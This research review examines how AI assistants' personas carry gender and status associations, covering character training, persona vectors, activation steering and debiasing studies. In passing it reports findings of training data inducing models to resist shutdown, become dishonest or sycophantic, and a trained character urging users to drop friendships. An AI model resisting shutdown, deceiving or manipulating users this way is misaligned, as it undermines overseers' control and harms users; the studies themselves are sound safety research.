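"What is cryptography?" gets a low status score and "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance" gets a high one, perhaps because people ask questions and give commands. An assistant that carefully asks what the user meant could therefore get a lower status score. The word "asked" can't be the only cause of the correlation, because removing phrases one or two at a time did not change the results. The same check is impossible for gender, which has only one phrase at each end.

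Cheng and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgements. Four students each labelled 600 texts, 120 for each dimension, deciding, for example, whether a text seemed more likely to come from a feminine or a masculine person. On every dimension, the two groups of labelled texts had significantly different scores, in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the scores reflect impressions people share rather than quirks of GPT-2.

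The students' labels are weaker evidence for the correlations. The students labelled a separate sample for each dimension, so the study doesn't show whether people also find the feminine-sounding answers low in status. They knew the project and worked on closely related research, and they agreed only moderately about warmth and gender. Even where they agree with GPT-2's score, the score may still reflect a stereotype, because GPT-2 and the four students may have learned the same one, such as that offers of help sound feminine. A better check would have different people rate the same answers for gender, warmth and status, without knowing what the others were rating.

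### How a masculine average fits with a feminine correlation

The masculine lean in the chat experiment and the feminine correlation in HumT don't contradict each other, because one is an average and the other is a trend. Suppose that the femininity readers perceive in a text is roughly

$$f=a+b\,h,$$

where $h$ is how human-like its tone is. The HumT result suggests that $b$ is positive, so a more human-like answer should seem more feminine than a less human-like one. The average can still be on the masculine side if $a$ is low enough, and a habit of assuming that unknown speakers are men would lower $a$.

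Fadaei and colleagues told their models to be as human-like as possible. If the equation is roughly right, readers should rate the default assistant's more formal answers as more masculine than 2.73. Their experiment couldn't test this because every model wrote informally.

The subject matter of the answers could lower $a$ further. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) compared people's concreteness ratings of about 100,000 words and phrases with the gender associations of those terms in 12 language models. In all 12, the more abstract terms were more masculine, with an average correlation of 0.17. On a scale where 5 is most concrete, the most feminine tenth of terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The words that people and language models associated with abstract words were also more masculine. An assistant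 often explains abstract things, so it might sound slightly masculine for that reason alone. But the correlation is weak, and the study concerns concepts rather than the tone of whole answers.

In the data that Cheng and colleagues analysed, people preferred answers that were less human-like, less feminine, less warm and higher in status than the ones they rejected. The difference in human-like tone was about 4% in the dataset where it was largest. Training on these preferences could also make an assistant sound more masculine. But most of the models' answers were more human-like than ordinary web text, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to post-training. The net effect of post-training is therefore unclear.

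There is less evidence on status than on gender. Neither Fadaei and colleagues nor Wong and Kim asked participants what status the model seemed to have. The claim that human-like answers sound low in status depends on the GPT-2 scores and the students' labels.

### Sex-role questionnaires

Researchers have also given chat models the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire from 1974. People rate from 1 to 7 how well each of 60 adjectives describes them. Twenty of the adjectives are stereotypically masculine, such as "dominant", 20 are stereotypically feminine and the rest are filler.

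Two studies of GPT-4 found differences in opposite directions between its masculine and feminine averages. Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, subtracted the masculine average from the feminine one and got between −0.16 and −0.50, depending on the temperature. These scores are slightly masculine but within the inventory's androgynous range. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who is ChatGPT?*, found a masculine average of 4.1 and a feminine average of 4.7. The difference of 0.6 would count as near-feminine in the first study. Huang and colleagues used a different scoring rule and classified four of the ten runs as masculine, six as undifferentiated and none as feminine.

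The prompts differed too. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 to reply only with numbers. Barua and colleagues gave it the instructions a person would get, and it sometimes refused to answer the tests because it was an AI. When a trait's direction depends on the instructions and the scoring rule, it is hard to attribute that trait to the model's character.

Even a stable score might not predict how the model writes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the correlations between models' test scores and their behaviour were negative or weakly positive for four moral values, including care and fairness. There seem to be no published Bem scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, but given these problems, that probably matters little.

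### Languages in which "I" has a gender

A model can talk about itself in English without ever indicating a gender, but many languages make this harder. To say "I did" in Polish, a speaker must choose between the feminine *zrobiłam* and the masculine *zrobiłem*. Hindi and Urdu mark the speaker's gender on many verbs, Hebrew marks it in the present tense, and Spanish marks it on adjectives such as the word for "delighted". These forms could be valuable evidence because the model produces them itself, and nobody has to judge whether its tone seems feminine.

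So far the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Krytyka Polityczna's *What gender is ChatGPT?* describes a conversation in Polish in which ChatGPT used a feminine form for itself when the researcher Karolina Drożdż asked for help choosing a cosmetic. When she asked why, it answered that Polish often associates feminine forms with helping and advising, and that it would use masculine forms in neutral or technical contexts. This would fit a stereotype about service, but a model's explanation of its own wording is not good evidence of the cause. The topic of cosmetics alone may have prompted the feminine form. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* summarises tests of 16 gender stereotypes in 30 languages, in which beauty was the trait that one European model associated most strongly with women.

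*Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a menstrual-health chatbot that researchers in Pakistan built with GPT-4o and that 13 women used for two weeks. The chatbot wrote in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters) and used feminine verbs for itself, such as *karungi* ("I will do"). The researchers had told it to be friendly, polite and supportive, but had not given it a gender. The feminine forms might have come from the topic, the supportive manner or the users, whose own verbs can reveal that they are women.

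A systematic study would put the same technical, medical and emotional questions to several models in these languages, with some users writing as women, some as men and some with no sign of gender. Researchers would also have to count the answers that avoid gendered forms, since a model can often rephrase to do so. They would need to compare the answers with human writing too, because masculine forms are the grammatical default in many languages. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) calls for a separate study of how consistently models keep to one gender over long conversations. Part of the method already exists in *EuroGEST* (2025), a multilingual test of gender stereotypes for which annotators marked whether a sentence's grammar showed the speaker to be a man or a woman.

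A chatbot that writes as a woman can reproduce a stereotype about care and still be what a user wants. One user of the Urdu chatbot felt more comfortable with it for this reason, and *Designing Around Stigma* notes that about 95% of women in Pakistan prefer a female gynaecologist.

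## Checking what character training brings along

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI write down the traits they want and train their models to show them, but they don't publish the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version in *Open Character Training* and released its code, training data and trained models. They gave 11 characters, including loving, remorseful, sarcastic and mathematical ones, to each of three small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Researchers could use these models to check whether training an assistant to be kind also makes it seem more feminine, or whether training it to apologise also makes it seem lower in status.

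### How Open Character Training works

The method has four steps:

1. Write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The loving character's includes "My conversational tone is calm, patient, and supportive".
2. Give the constitution to a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, and have it answer a set of prompts in character. The student (the model in training) answers the same prompts without the constitution. Some prompts come from a general dataset, and about 500 relate to the character.
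3. Train the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
4. Have the student write 10,000 texts about itself and hold 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then train it on the results.

The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$, a teacher's answer $y_T$ and a student's answer $y_S$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_T\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_T\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_S\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_S\mid x)}\right).$$

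Here $\pi$ is the probability the student now assigns to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before this training, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which Maiya and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the student stays to its starting point.

The formula contains only the probabilities of whole answers, so it doesn't identify which difference between the two answers is the intended trait. If the teacher's kind answers also use more endearments, or mention mothers more often than fathers, the student can learn those habits along with the kindness.

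The new character is hard to dislodge. Maiya and colleagues started conversations with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue them. A classifier used to identify the character scored 0.86 to 0.95 (1 is perfect) on the fully trained models, and 0.66 to 0.84 on models trained without the fourth step. An association learned along with the character might be just as persistent.

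### Where an unstated association could enter

None of the constitutions gives the assistant a gender, a nationality or a social class, but their wording could suggest one. The loving assistant is gentle and supportive, while the mathematical one values logic and precision. The remorseful assistant sounds like someone of low status because it speaks timidly, takes the blame for misunderstandings and suggests that others could do better. Before training, a researcher could test for these associations by showing each constitution to a base model and measuring how likely the model is to describe the speaker as a woman.

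The prompts also affect what the student learns. In one prompt, for a character devoted to humanity's wellbeing, a user who can't get a job is considering a more typical Western man's name. The teacher's answer will teach the student something about gender and culture that isn't in the constitution.

The student also learns how its teacher writes. Every preferred answer comes from GLM 4.5 Air and every rejected one from the student, so the training reinforces any habit that distinguishes the two models, even one the constitution doesn't mention. The average rank correlation between the three students' preferences among 144 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The shared constitution probably explains much of this convergence, but the shared teacher may have contributed. Training another student on answers that GLM wrote without a constitution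 could separate the two effects.

Stereotypes could probably enter most easily through the self-descriptions. One prompt asks the student for a detailed personal backstory, and another asks for a long biography in the style of Wikipedia. The student has to invent details that its constitution lacks, and then trains on them. For example, a Llama model with the nonchalant character wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The instructions describe the assistant as an AI, which should limit how often it invents a childhood or a spouse. But the design includes 1,000 backstories for each of the 33 combinations of model and character, so it would be easy to count how many suggest a gender or a class.

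In some forms of character training, a judge model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, so the judge's associations can influence the result. Open Character Training uses judges only in its evaluation, because during training the teacher's answer is always preferred. In the evaluation, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the teacher, labeled the trait the answer showed. If GLM tends to label gentle answers as deferential, the evaluation could show a change that people wouldn't notice.

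None of the 144 traits in that evaluation names a gender, but they include "deferential", "assertive", "authoritative" and "technical". People could rate how feminine or high-status each word seems. A researcher could then leave out the words closest to the constitution and check whether the remaining traits that became more common were stereotypically feminine.

### Looking for gender and status in the training data

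Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, could reveal some of these associations before training starts. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) computes it as the difference between the model's average activations when it is told to show the trait and when it is told to do the opposite.

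To screen $n$ preference pairs, a researcher could run both answers in each pair through the untrained student, average the activations $h$ over each answer, and measure how much further the teacher's answers extend along the vector $v_t$ for a trait $t$:

$$d_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big(h(y_{T,i})-h(y_{S,i})\big)\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

If $d_t$ is positive, the preferred answers show more of the trait than the rejected ones, so training should increase the trait. The vector could come from answers written as a woman and as a man for gender, or as a senior and a junior employee for status.

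The result would need a comparison with the ordinary writing of the teacher, GLM. Suppose the loving data scored 0.40 on the feminine direction, and GLM's answers without a constitution scored 0.25. Then only 0.15 would come from the loving character.

Warmth is a harder problem. Models told to sound feminine write more warmly, so any kind answer will score as somewhat feminine. The researcher can remove the part of the gender vector that lies along a warmth vector $\hat v_w$ (scaled to length 1):

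$$v'_g=v_g-(v_g\cdot\hat v_w)\,\hat v_w$$

A shift along $v'_g$ would suggest that the data contain something feminine beyond the warmth the developer wanted.

Researchers studying persona vectors have mostly looked at other traits. Zeng and colleagues compiled what they describe as the broadest inventory so far, and none of its 53 traits concerns gender, race, culture or social status.

### When training on one trait brings out another

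In a well-known example of training with unexpected side effects, a model trained on outdated bird names answered as if it were living in the 19th century. Such a model might also express 19th-century views about women's work, and a developer who saw only bird names in the training data would have little reason to check.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such datasets. The researchers found 6,575, most with about 150 prompts and answers, that increased one of eight behaviours in a small Qwen model. The behaviours include acting distressed, resisting shutdown and answering as if from the 19th century, but none concerns gender or status. When the researchers trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the datasets had their side effect in all five, as did 85% of those for the 19th-century persona.

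People were poor at predicting these effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from the datasets and tried to pick a behaviour that the data induced. They were right 63% of the time, but guessing would have given 50% because many datasets induced several behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but much of its success came from answering "resisting shutdown", which was true of 67% of the datasets. It picked the search's target behaviour 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers. Reading the loving character's training data for stereotypes is therefore worthwhile but unlikely to be enough. Ye and colleagues also cite a case in which a dataset about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, more dishonest.

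These searches find side effects but don't establish where they come from. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) created an association and then triggered it. The researchers wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated habits, mixed them with ordinary web text and trained a model to predict the combined text. One character, Ducky, explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. After this training, the model showed almost no sign of either habit. But when the researchers trained it to explain science in Ducky's style, it also started telling users to let their friendships go.

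Across three characters and two models, the untrained habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. It did not appear in models that were not trained on the documents. The effect was also fairly specific to the habits in the documents. In one of the models, training on a similar habit that the documents didn't describe, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the untrained habit in at most 10% of answers.

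Two habits could even become linked through a third. When some documents paired habit A with habit B and others paired B with C, a model trained on A showed C in 64% to 100% of its answers, although no document described A and C together. In the same way, a model might learn from some texts that nurses are patient and from others that nurses are women, and training it to be patient might then make it more feminine.

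This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but Hahm and colleagues used characters whose two habits always went together. Real text describes plenty of patient men, so the association between patience and women should be much weaker. A more realistic test would vary the share of patient characters who are women, from 50% to 100%, and find the share at which the assistant changes.

Character training may also affect what a model represents as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used Open Character Training to create 15 historical personas, including Darwin. The researchers had each persona state a false belief common in its time, such as that light travels through an ether, and then challenged the claim. Llama 3.3 70B defended the claim 62.3% of the time after character training, compared with 14.2% after simpler training on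 in-character answers.

The internal change was smaller. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, character training moved the period beliefs up by 0.124 and the simpler training by 0.05. The evaluation kept a prompt that named the persona, so it doesn't show what the default assistant would accept. Still, it suggests that character training can change how the model internally represents a character's beliefs, as well as what it says. Repeating the test with only period beliefs about women's abilities would show whether this extends to stereotypes.

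The spread of a trait from one topic to another can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and tested them on others. The rate on the new topic, $p_{\text{new}}$, followed the rate on the training topic, $p_{\text{train}}$, according to

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}}),$$

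where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage to its position on a normal curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each pair of topics. With invented values of −0.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.8 for $\beta$, a trait in 50% of answers on the training topic would appear in 31% on the new one, and a trait in 90% would appear in 70%.

The line explained at least 90% of the variation in each of the 14 topic pairs in the main analysis. When the researchers predicted a model they had left out of the calculation, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe answers. Common ways of limiting what a model learns barely changed the slope. Training only the last few layers did reduce the spread of unsafe answers, but not of sycophancy.

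Mukherjee and colleagues predict how far one trait spreads across topics, but a stereotype would involve one trait bringing out a different one. The same equation could describe this effect if $p_{\text{train}}$ were the rate of patient answers and $p_{\text{new}}$ the rate at which the assistant refers to itself as a woman, though there is no guarantee that those rates would also fall on a line.

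### Defining the assistant during pretraining

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried introducing the assistant from the start of pretraining, so that it would depend less on the characters that happened to be in the training text. They added short first-person comments, each preceded by a marker for the assistant, to about 10% of the training documents. Another model wrote the comments according to a constitution. Post-training then taught the model to answer users in the same voice.

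One comparison used models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). When the comments appeared from the beginning of training, the assistant ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. When they appeared only near the end or not at all, it ranked learning and creativity highest. Early training can therefore have a lasting effect on the assistant's values.

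The main evaluations cover the constitution, moral dilemmas, resistance to misuse and general ability, but not social bias. The results there could well be mixed. The original documents stay in the training data, so the model can still learn that most nurses are women, though a well-defined assistant might draw on that association less. But a single Qwen model wrote both the comments and the post-training answers, so any stereotypes in its writing could now enter training much earlier. Minder and colleagues released the models with and without the comments, and comparing how feminine or high-status their assistants sound would test fairly directly whether the character inherits stereotypes.

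Other evidence also suggests that character directions form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for four traits, taken from early in OLMo 3's pretraining, still steered the finished assistant. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the model expressed the traits, suppressing them mainly during the DPO stage. If gender works the same way, a gender direction from the base model should still be useful for studying the assistant.

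### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues used persona vectors to map which traits two chat models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, show by default and which they suppress. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100 with and without steering. A trait was "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added little, "steerable" if it started lower and steering raised it by at least 10 points, and "intractable" if the method couldn't bring it out.

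By default, both models were patient and gentle with children's questions, empathetic with patients, and autonomous, resourceful and goal-oriented when given tasks. The models may be adapting to the situation in the way their developers wanted. This explanation is simpler than inferring a feminine assistant from the traits in the classroom and clinic, or a masculine one from those in the tasks. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of 17 clinical traits were desirable, and the judgements matched the models' defaults on 16.

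The steerable traits included sycophancy, exaggeration and making things up, which fits the idea that post-training suppresses them. But the audit didn't include base models, so it can't show which traits post-training suppressed and which were rare from the start. One of the two models tested, gpt-oss-20b, was also the judge.

The researchers couldn't extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the examples. They then took the vector from a version that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral and added it to the original model, whose evil score peaked at 61.6. A model that refuses to write as a stereotyped secretary might likewise still represent the stereotype, so failing to extract the vector wouldn't show that the stereotype is absent.

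### A before-and-after test

To find out what character training adds, a researcher should run the same tests on a base model, the assistant made from it and a character-trained version of that assistant. Qwen 2.5 7B is a good candidate because all three versions are public and it is one of the few models in which occupational role vectors have clearly changed behaviour.

The association test would measure the odds of a female or male word after a sentence about a profession, because a base model can't reliably follow the instructions of the Word Association Test. For the role-vector comparison, the researcher would run the same answers through all three versions and measure where the default assistant, the nurse and the engineer fall along a gender direction. For the output audit, the researcher would ask each version ordinary questions with no role assigned, and have people rate the gender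 and status that the answers suggest. All three versions should get the prompts in the same format, since a difference in format could be mistaken for an effect of training.

| Base model | Assistant | Character-trained version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered lean | Same lean | Same lean | The lean came from pretraining and survived |
| No lean | Lean | Same lean | Ordinary post-training added it |
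| No lean | No lean | Lean | Character training added it |
| Lean | Lean in activations only | Lean in activations and answers | Post-training hid the lean and character training brought it back |

Training can also rotate the directions. After training that made Llama 3.3 70B broadly misaligned, Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 between the model's old and new truth directions. The researcher should therefore measure gender twice in each version of the model, once with the base model's gender direction and once with a new direction computed from that version.

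Testing between the stages of training would also be useful. Zhou and colleagues found that OLMo 3's persona effects changed unevenly mostly during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. Multiplying every effect by the same number removed about 3% of the prediction error for that stage, compared with 73% for the DPO stage. The training on self-descriptions may therefore be the stage of Open Character Training most likely to cause uneven changes.

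The output audit could easily miss a real change. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined a Gemma model that researchers had trained to make a hidden assumption about the user's gender. Two automated methods for comparing models failed to find it. Two judge models were then used to check for it directly. Both flagged more such assumptions in the original model than in the trained one, and their results differed on the English prompts. The assumption appeared in only 30% of answers even on one prompt chosen to bring it out.

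Audits are difficult partly because they need large samples. If a habit appears in 10% of one model's answers and 15% of another's, an audit needs about 680 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The audit should also cover how each version writes about people of unspecified gender. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) found that three versions of GPT-4 wrote about "people" roughly as favourably as they did about women.

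The most informative control would be the student trained on GLM's answers without a constitution. Testing several characters would also help. If the loving version moved in a feminine direction and the mathematical one in a masculine direction, the characters would be the likely cause. If both moved the same way, the teacher or the training procedure would be a better explanation.

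## Steering a persona, correcting its biases and checking the result

Researchers use "steering" for two techniques. One tells the model in its prompt what sort of character to be. The other changes the model's activations directly as it writes, leaving the prompt unchanged. Anyone can write a prompt, even for a commercial model, but activation steering requires access to the model's internals. A prompt also changes the activations, but only through the model's ordinary processing of text, so its writer doesn't choose the direction or size of the change.

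### Personality prompts and bias

If a kinder persona also made a model fairer, developers would have a very easy way to correct bias. Feng and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used HEXACO, a psychological model with six personality traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Each of their 12 personas was high or low in one trait. The highly agreeable persona, for example, forgives people and controls its temper.

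The first test used questions that don't contain enough information to answer. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The right answer is always that nobody can tell. If a share $e$ of the answers are wrong, and a share $s$ of those errors follow the stereotype, the bias score is

$$100\,e\,(2s-1).$$

A model that gets 20% of the questions wrong, and follows the stereotype in three quarters of its errors, scores 10.

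With no persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender and race, but 70.0 on physical appearance and 46.7 on socioeconomic status. Llama scored 20.0 on gender and 86.7 on appearance. The personas mostly left the high scores high or raised them. Llama reached 100 on both appearance and socioeconomic status with a persona low in honesty-humility. But the category scores Feng and colleagues quote are all multiples of 3.33, so each category probably has about 30 questions. A change of ten points may therefore come from only three questions.

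In the second test, the models continued Wikipedia-style sentences about people from different groups, and a program scored how positive each continuation was, from −1 to 1. The researchers measured fairness by the between-group gap, which is the average difference between every pair of groups. For $K$ groups with average scores $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$, it is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\mu_i-\mu_j|.$$

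Suppose three groups average 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The pairs differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the gap is 0.2. If a kinder persona adds 0.3 to every score, the averages become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the gap is still 0.2. The model now writes more warmly about all three groups, but it still favours the same groups by the same amount.

Something like this seems to have happened. The personas often changed the tone considerably, but few of the 144 changes in the gap were statistically significant. The significant changes went in both directions, as these examples show.

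| Model and groups | Gap with no persona | Persona | Gap with the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, race | 0.152 | high agreeableness | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, religion | 0.076 | high emotionality | 0.180 |
| Llama, gender | 0.064 | low agreeableness | 0.363 |

This is decent evidence that personality prompts don't reliably correct bias, but weaker evidence that they leave the gap unchanged, because the measurements are noisy. Most groups had only 50 continuations, and judging by the width of the published intervals, two groups that didn't truly differ would still show a gap of about 0.05. GPT-4o-mini's racial gap was smaller under 11 of the 12 personas, but this could be either a real improvement or the result of a large gap, by chance, in the one sample with no persona. When a second judge model scored some of the same texts, its scores matched the program's on whether a persona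 had widened or narrowed the gap only 54% of the time.

### Whether prompts change more than style

The third test was the Word Association Test, in which a model pairs words with names or groups. With no persona, the three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93, where 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype. The personas left nearly all scores unchanged, though the largest drop was 0.43. Feng and colleagues see this as a sign that persona prompts affect what a model expresses without changing its deeper associations.

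I don't think the test can show that, since it also measures output. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so a large internal change could leave the score at 1. If a persona cut the probability of pairing "timid" with Dianne from 99% to 60%, the model would still choose Dianne every time. Feng and colleagues contradict themselves on how much the ceiling matters. They write in their results that a score of 1 has plenty of room to fall, but in their limitations that it has no room to move. The score can fall, but only if the model's preference for a word reverses.

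Other evidence also counts against the idea that the test reveals a fixed inner layer. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell sharply when researchers switched on reasoning, which doesn't change the model's weights. Prompts also affect internal representations. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, persona prompts moved the activations, though mostly outside the empathy directions. To find out whether a persona weakens a stereotype internally, an experimenter could compare the probabilities of the two names with and without the persona, and check whether the activations move along a gender direction.

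### Personality and gendered language in English and Hindi

Even if personality prompts don't remove bias, they can change how gendered a text sounds. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had six models write 23,400 short texts as workers in India. Each text was a typical document from one of 50 occupations, such as a teacher's lesson plan or a nurse's care report. The prompts varied the worker's gender, and most also gave the worker a high or low level of one of nine traits: the six HEXACO traits plus Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

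The researchers scored each sentence much as the Word Embedding Association Test scores a word, so a positive score means the sentence is closer to stereotypically male language than to stereotypically female language. They gave each text the score of its sentence furthest from zero. Machiavellianism, psychopathy, agreeableness and honesty-humility each shifted the score in the masculine direction, and by more than the gender label did. Openness and emotionality shifted it in the feminine direction. Hindi texts were more masculine to begin with in most of the models, but personality changed them less.

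Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that prosocial traits tend to reduce bias, but their own results for agreeableness and honesty-humility contradict this. They also report a single effect for each trait, although each trait had a high and a low version, so it is hard to tell whether the forgiving character or the one who holds grudges sounded more masculine.

The word lists behind the score may explain some of the pattern. The male list includes "deceive", "bully", "brutal" and "hostile", so a scheming character will score as masculine even if nothing else in the text suggests a man. Three annotators judged the version with a personality more stereotyped than the version without one in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. That supports the general finding that personality matters, but it doesn't test whether the score gets the direction right.

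The texts reveal more than the averages. When prompted for a highly emotional engineer, Gemma wrote a man who boasted that his blueprint was a masterpiece and a woman who worried about accidents. A developer who gives an assistant both a gender and a personality could get a stereotype that neither instruction would produce alone.

### When an instruction to be fair overshoots

The most direct correction is to tell the model to avoid stereotypes. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had five models describe a Palestinian or an Israeli person, with and without a mention of the war in Gaza. They then repeated the prompts with an instruction to avoid harmful assumptions.

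The instruction lowered the share of men overall, regardless of the starting level. In GPT-4.1, the share fell from 76% to 45%. Llama 3.3 70B had started at about 38% and Qwen3 32B at about 10%, and the instruction replaced most of their men with women or non-binary people. The fairness instruction seems to have worked as an instruction to include fewer men, so it reduced the imbalance in GPT-4.1 and increased it in the other two models.

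Differences in jobs and class were harder to remove. In the war setting, Gemini still made some Palestinians water carriers and Qwen still made some of them scavengers, while Israelis kept jobs such as graphic designer and technology executive. Many of the other Palestinians became students, which avoids the stereotype without giving them a wider range of professions. The instruction worked better when the prompt didn't mention the war, with more Palestinians becoming professors and software engineers. With the instruction, bias came up more often in all five models' explanations of their choices, so a developer who read only the explanations might think that the correction had worked.

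### Side effects of activation steering

Activation steering gives the experimenter more control, but it usually changes other behaviours besides the intended one. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these side effects across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model towards about 50 of the behaviours, one at a time, and had a judge model score every answer for all 67.

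For each steered behaviour, about 22 to 33 of the possible side effects (33% to 50%) were statistically significant. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007.

Steering tended to make answers either longer, with more explanation and initiative, or shorter. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. Longer replies were typical of the feminine style in the chat experiment, so a developer who steers an assistant towards shorter answers may unintentionally make it sound more masculine.

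Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. Side effects often depend on which of the two traits is steered, which cosine similarity can't capture because it is symmetric. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

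The empathy study found something similar in Llama. The direction for asking follow-up questions was nearly at right angles to the one for acknowledging emotions (cosine 0.08), yet steering towards questions raised the question score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for acknowledging emotions by 0.225. A reply has limited space, so a question may take the place of a sympathetic remark.

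Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from text that the models had written without steering. They trained a probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour $j$ in a later layer, and fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activations from those of the layer where steering takes place. The predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

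For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be strongest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was less useful for predicting which side effects would be largest. How much a behaviour usually changes when someone steers the model towards something else was a better guide to that.

A researcher could use the formula to look for stereotypes. Given a vector for patience and a probe for feminine language, for example, it would predict whether making an assistant more patient also makes it sound more feminine. Even the strongest predicted effects are wrong about a quarter to a third of the time, so the researcher could use the predictions to choose what to test but would still need to run the tests.

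### When opposite errors cancel

A correction can also appear to work because of how the researcher averages the results. Suppose a model sees a picture of a man and a woman who are both doctors, and has to say which one is the doctor. With nothing to separate them, a fair model would choose each half the time. For an occupation $o$, let $\Delta(o)$ be the percentage of stereotyped choices minus the percentage of choices that go against the stereotype. This invented model strongly prefers men:

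| Occupation | Chooses the man | Chooses the woman | $\Delta(o)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Nurse | 80% | 20% | −60 points |

Choosing the man follows the stereotype for doctors and goes against it for nurses. The overall gap is the average of +60 and −60, which is 0. The bias per occupation is the average of the same two numbers without their signs, which is 60 points.

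Opposite errors can hide bias in real corrections too. *DSO* (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition, which builds a steering vector by subtracting average activations, much as persona vectors are built. On Gemma-3-12B, it cut the overall gap from 18.3 to 8.2 points but raised the bias per occupation from 26.5 to 30.9. The model made more choices that went against stereotypes overall, but its choices within each occupation depended more on gender.

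Their own method, Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), learns the correction by trial and error instead of computing a vector in advance. It changes an activation $h$ to

$$h'=h+\lambda(a\odot h+b),$$

where $a$ rescales each number in the activation, $b$ shifts it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. During training, the model loses a point when its choice goes the way it usually goes for that occupation, and gains a point otherwise. If it usually picks the male nurse, it gains by picking the female one, even though that choice fits the stereotype. This pushes each occupation separately towards an even split. Two further terms discourage the method from changing more of the model than it needs to. Training used only 600 examples.

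The table shows the results for two models that take images. In "clear images", only one of the two people has the job in question. The last column shows results on a general test of reasoning about images.

| Model | Strength $\lambda$ | Bias per occupation | Overall gap | Accuracy on clear images | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B VL | none | 25.8 | 18.0 | 96.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B VL | 0.2 | 15.4 | 6.6 | 95.7% | 44.9% |
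| Qwen2.5-7B VL | 1 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 80.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | none | 26.5 | 18.3 | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 95.4% | 47.3% |
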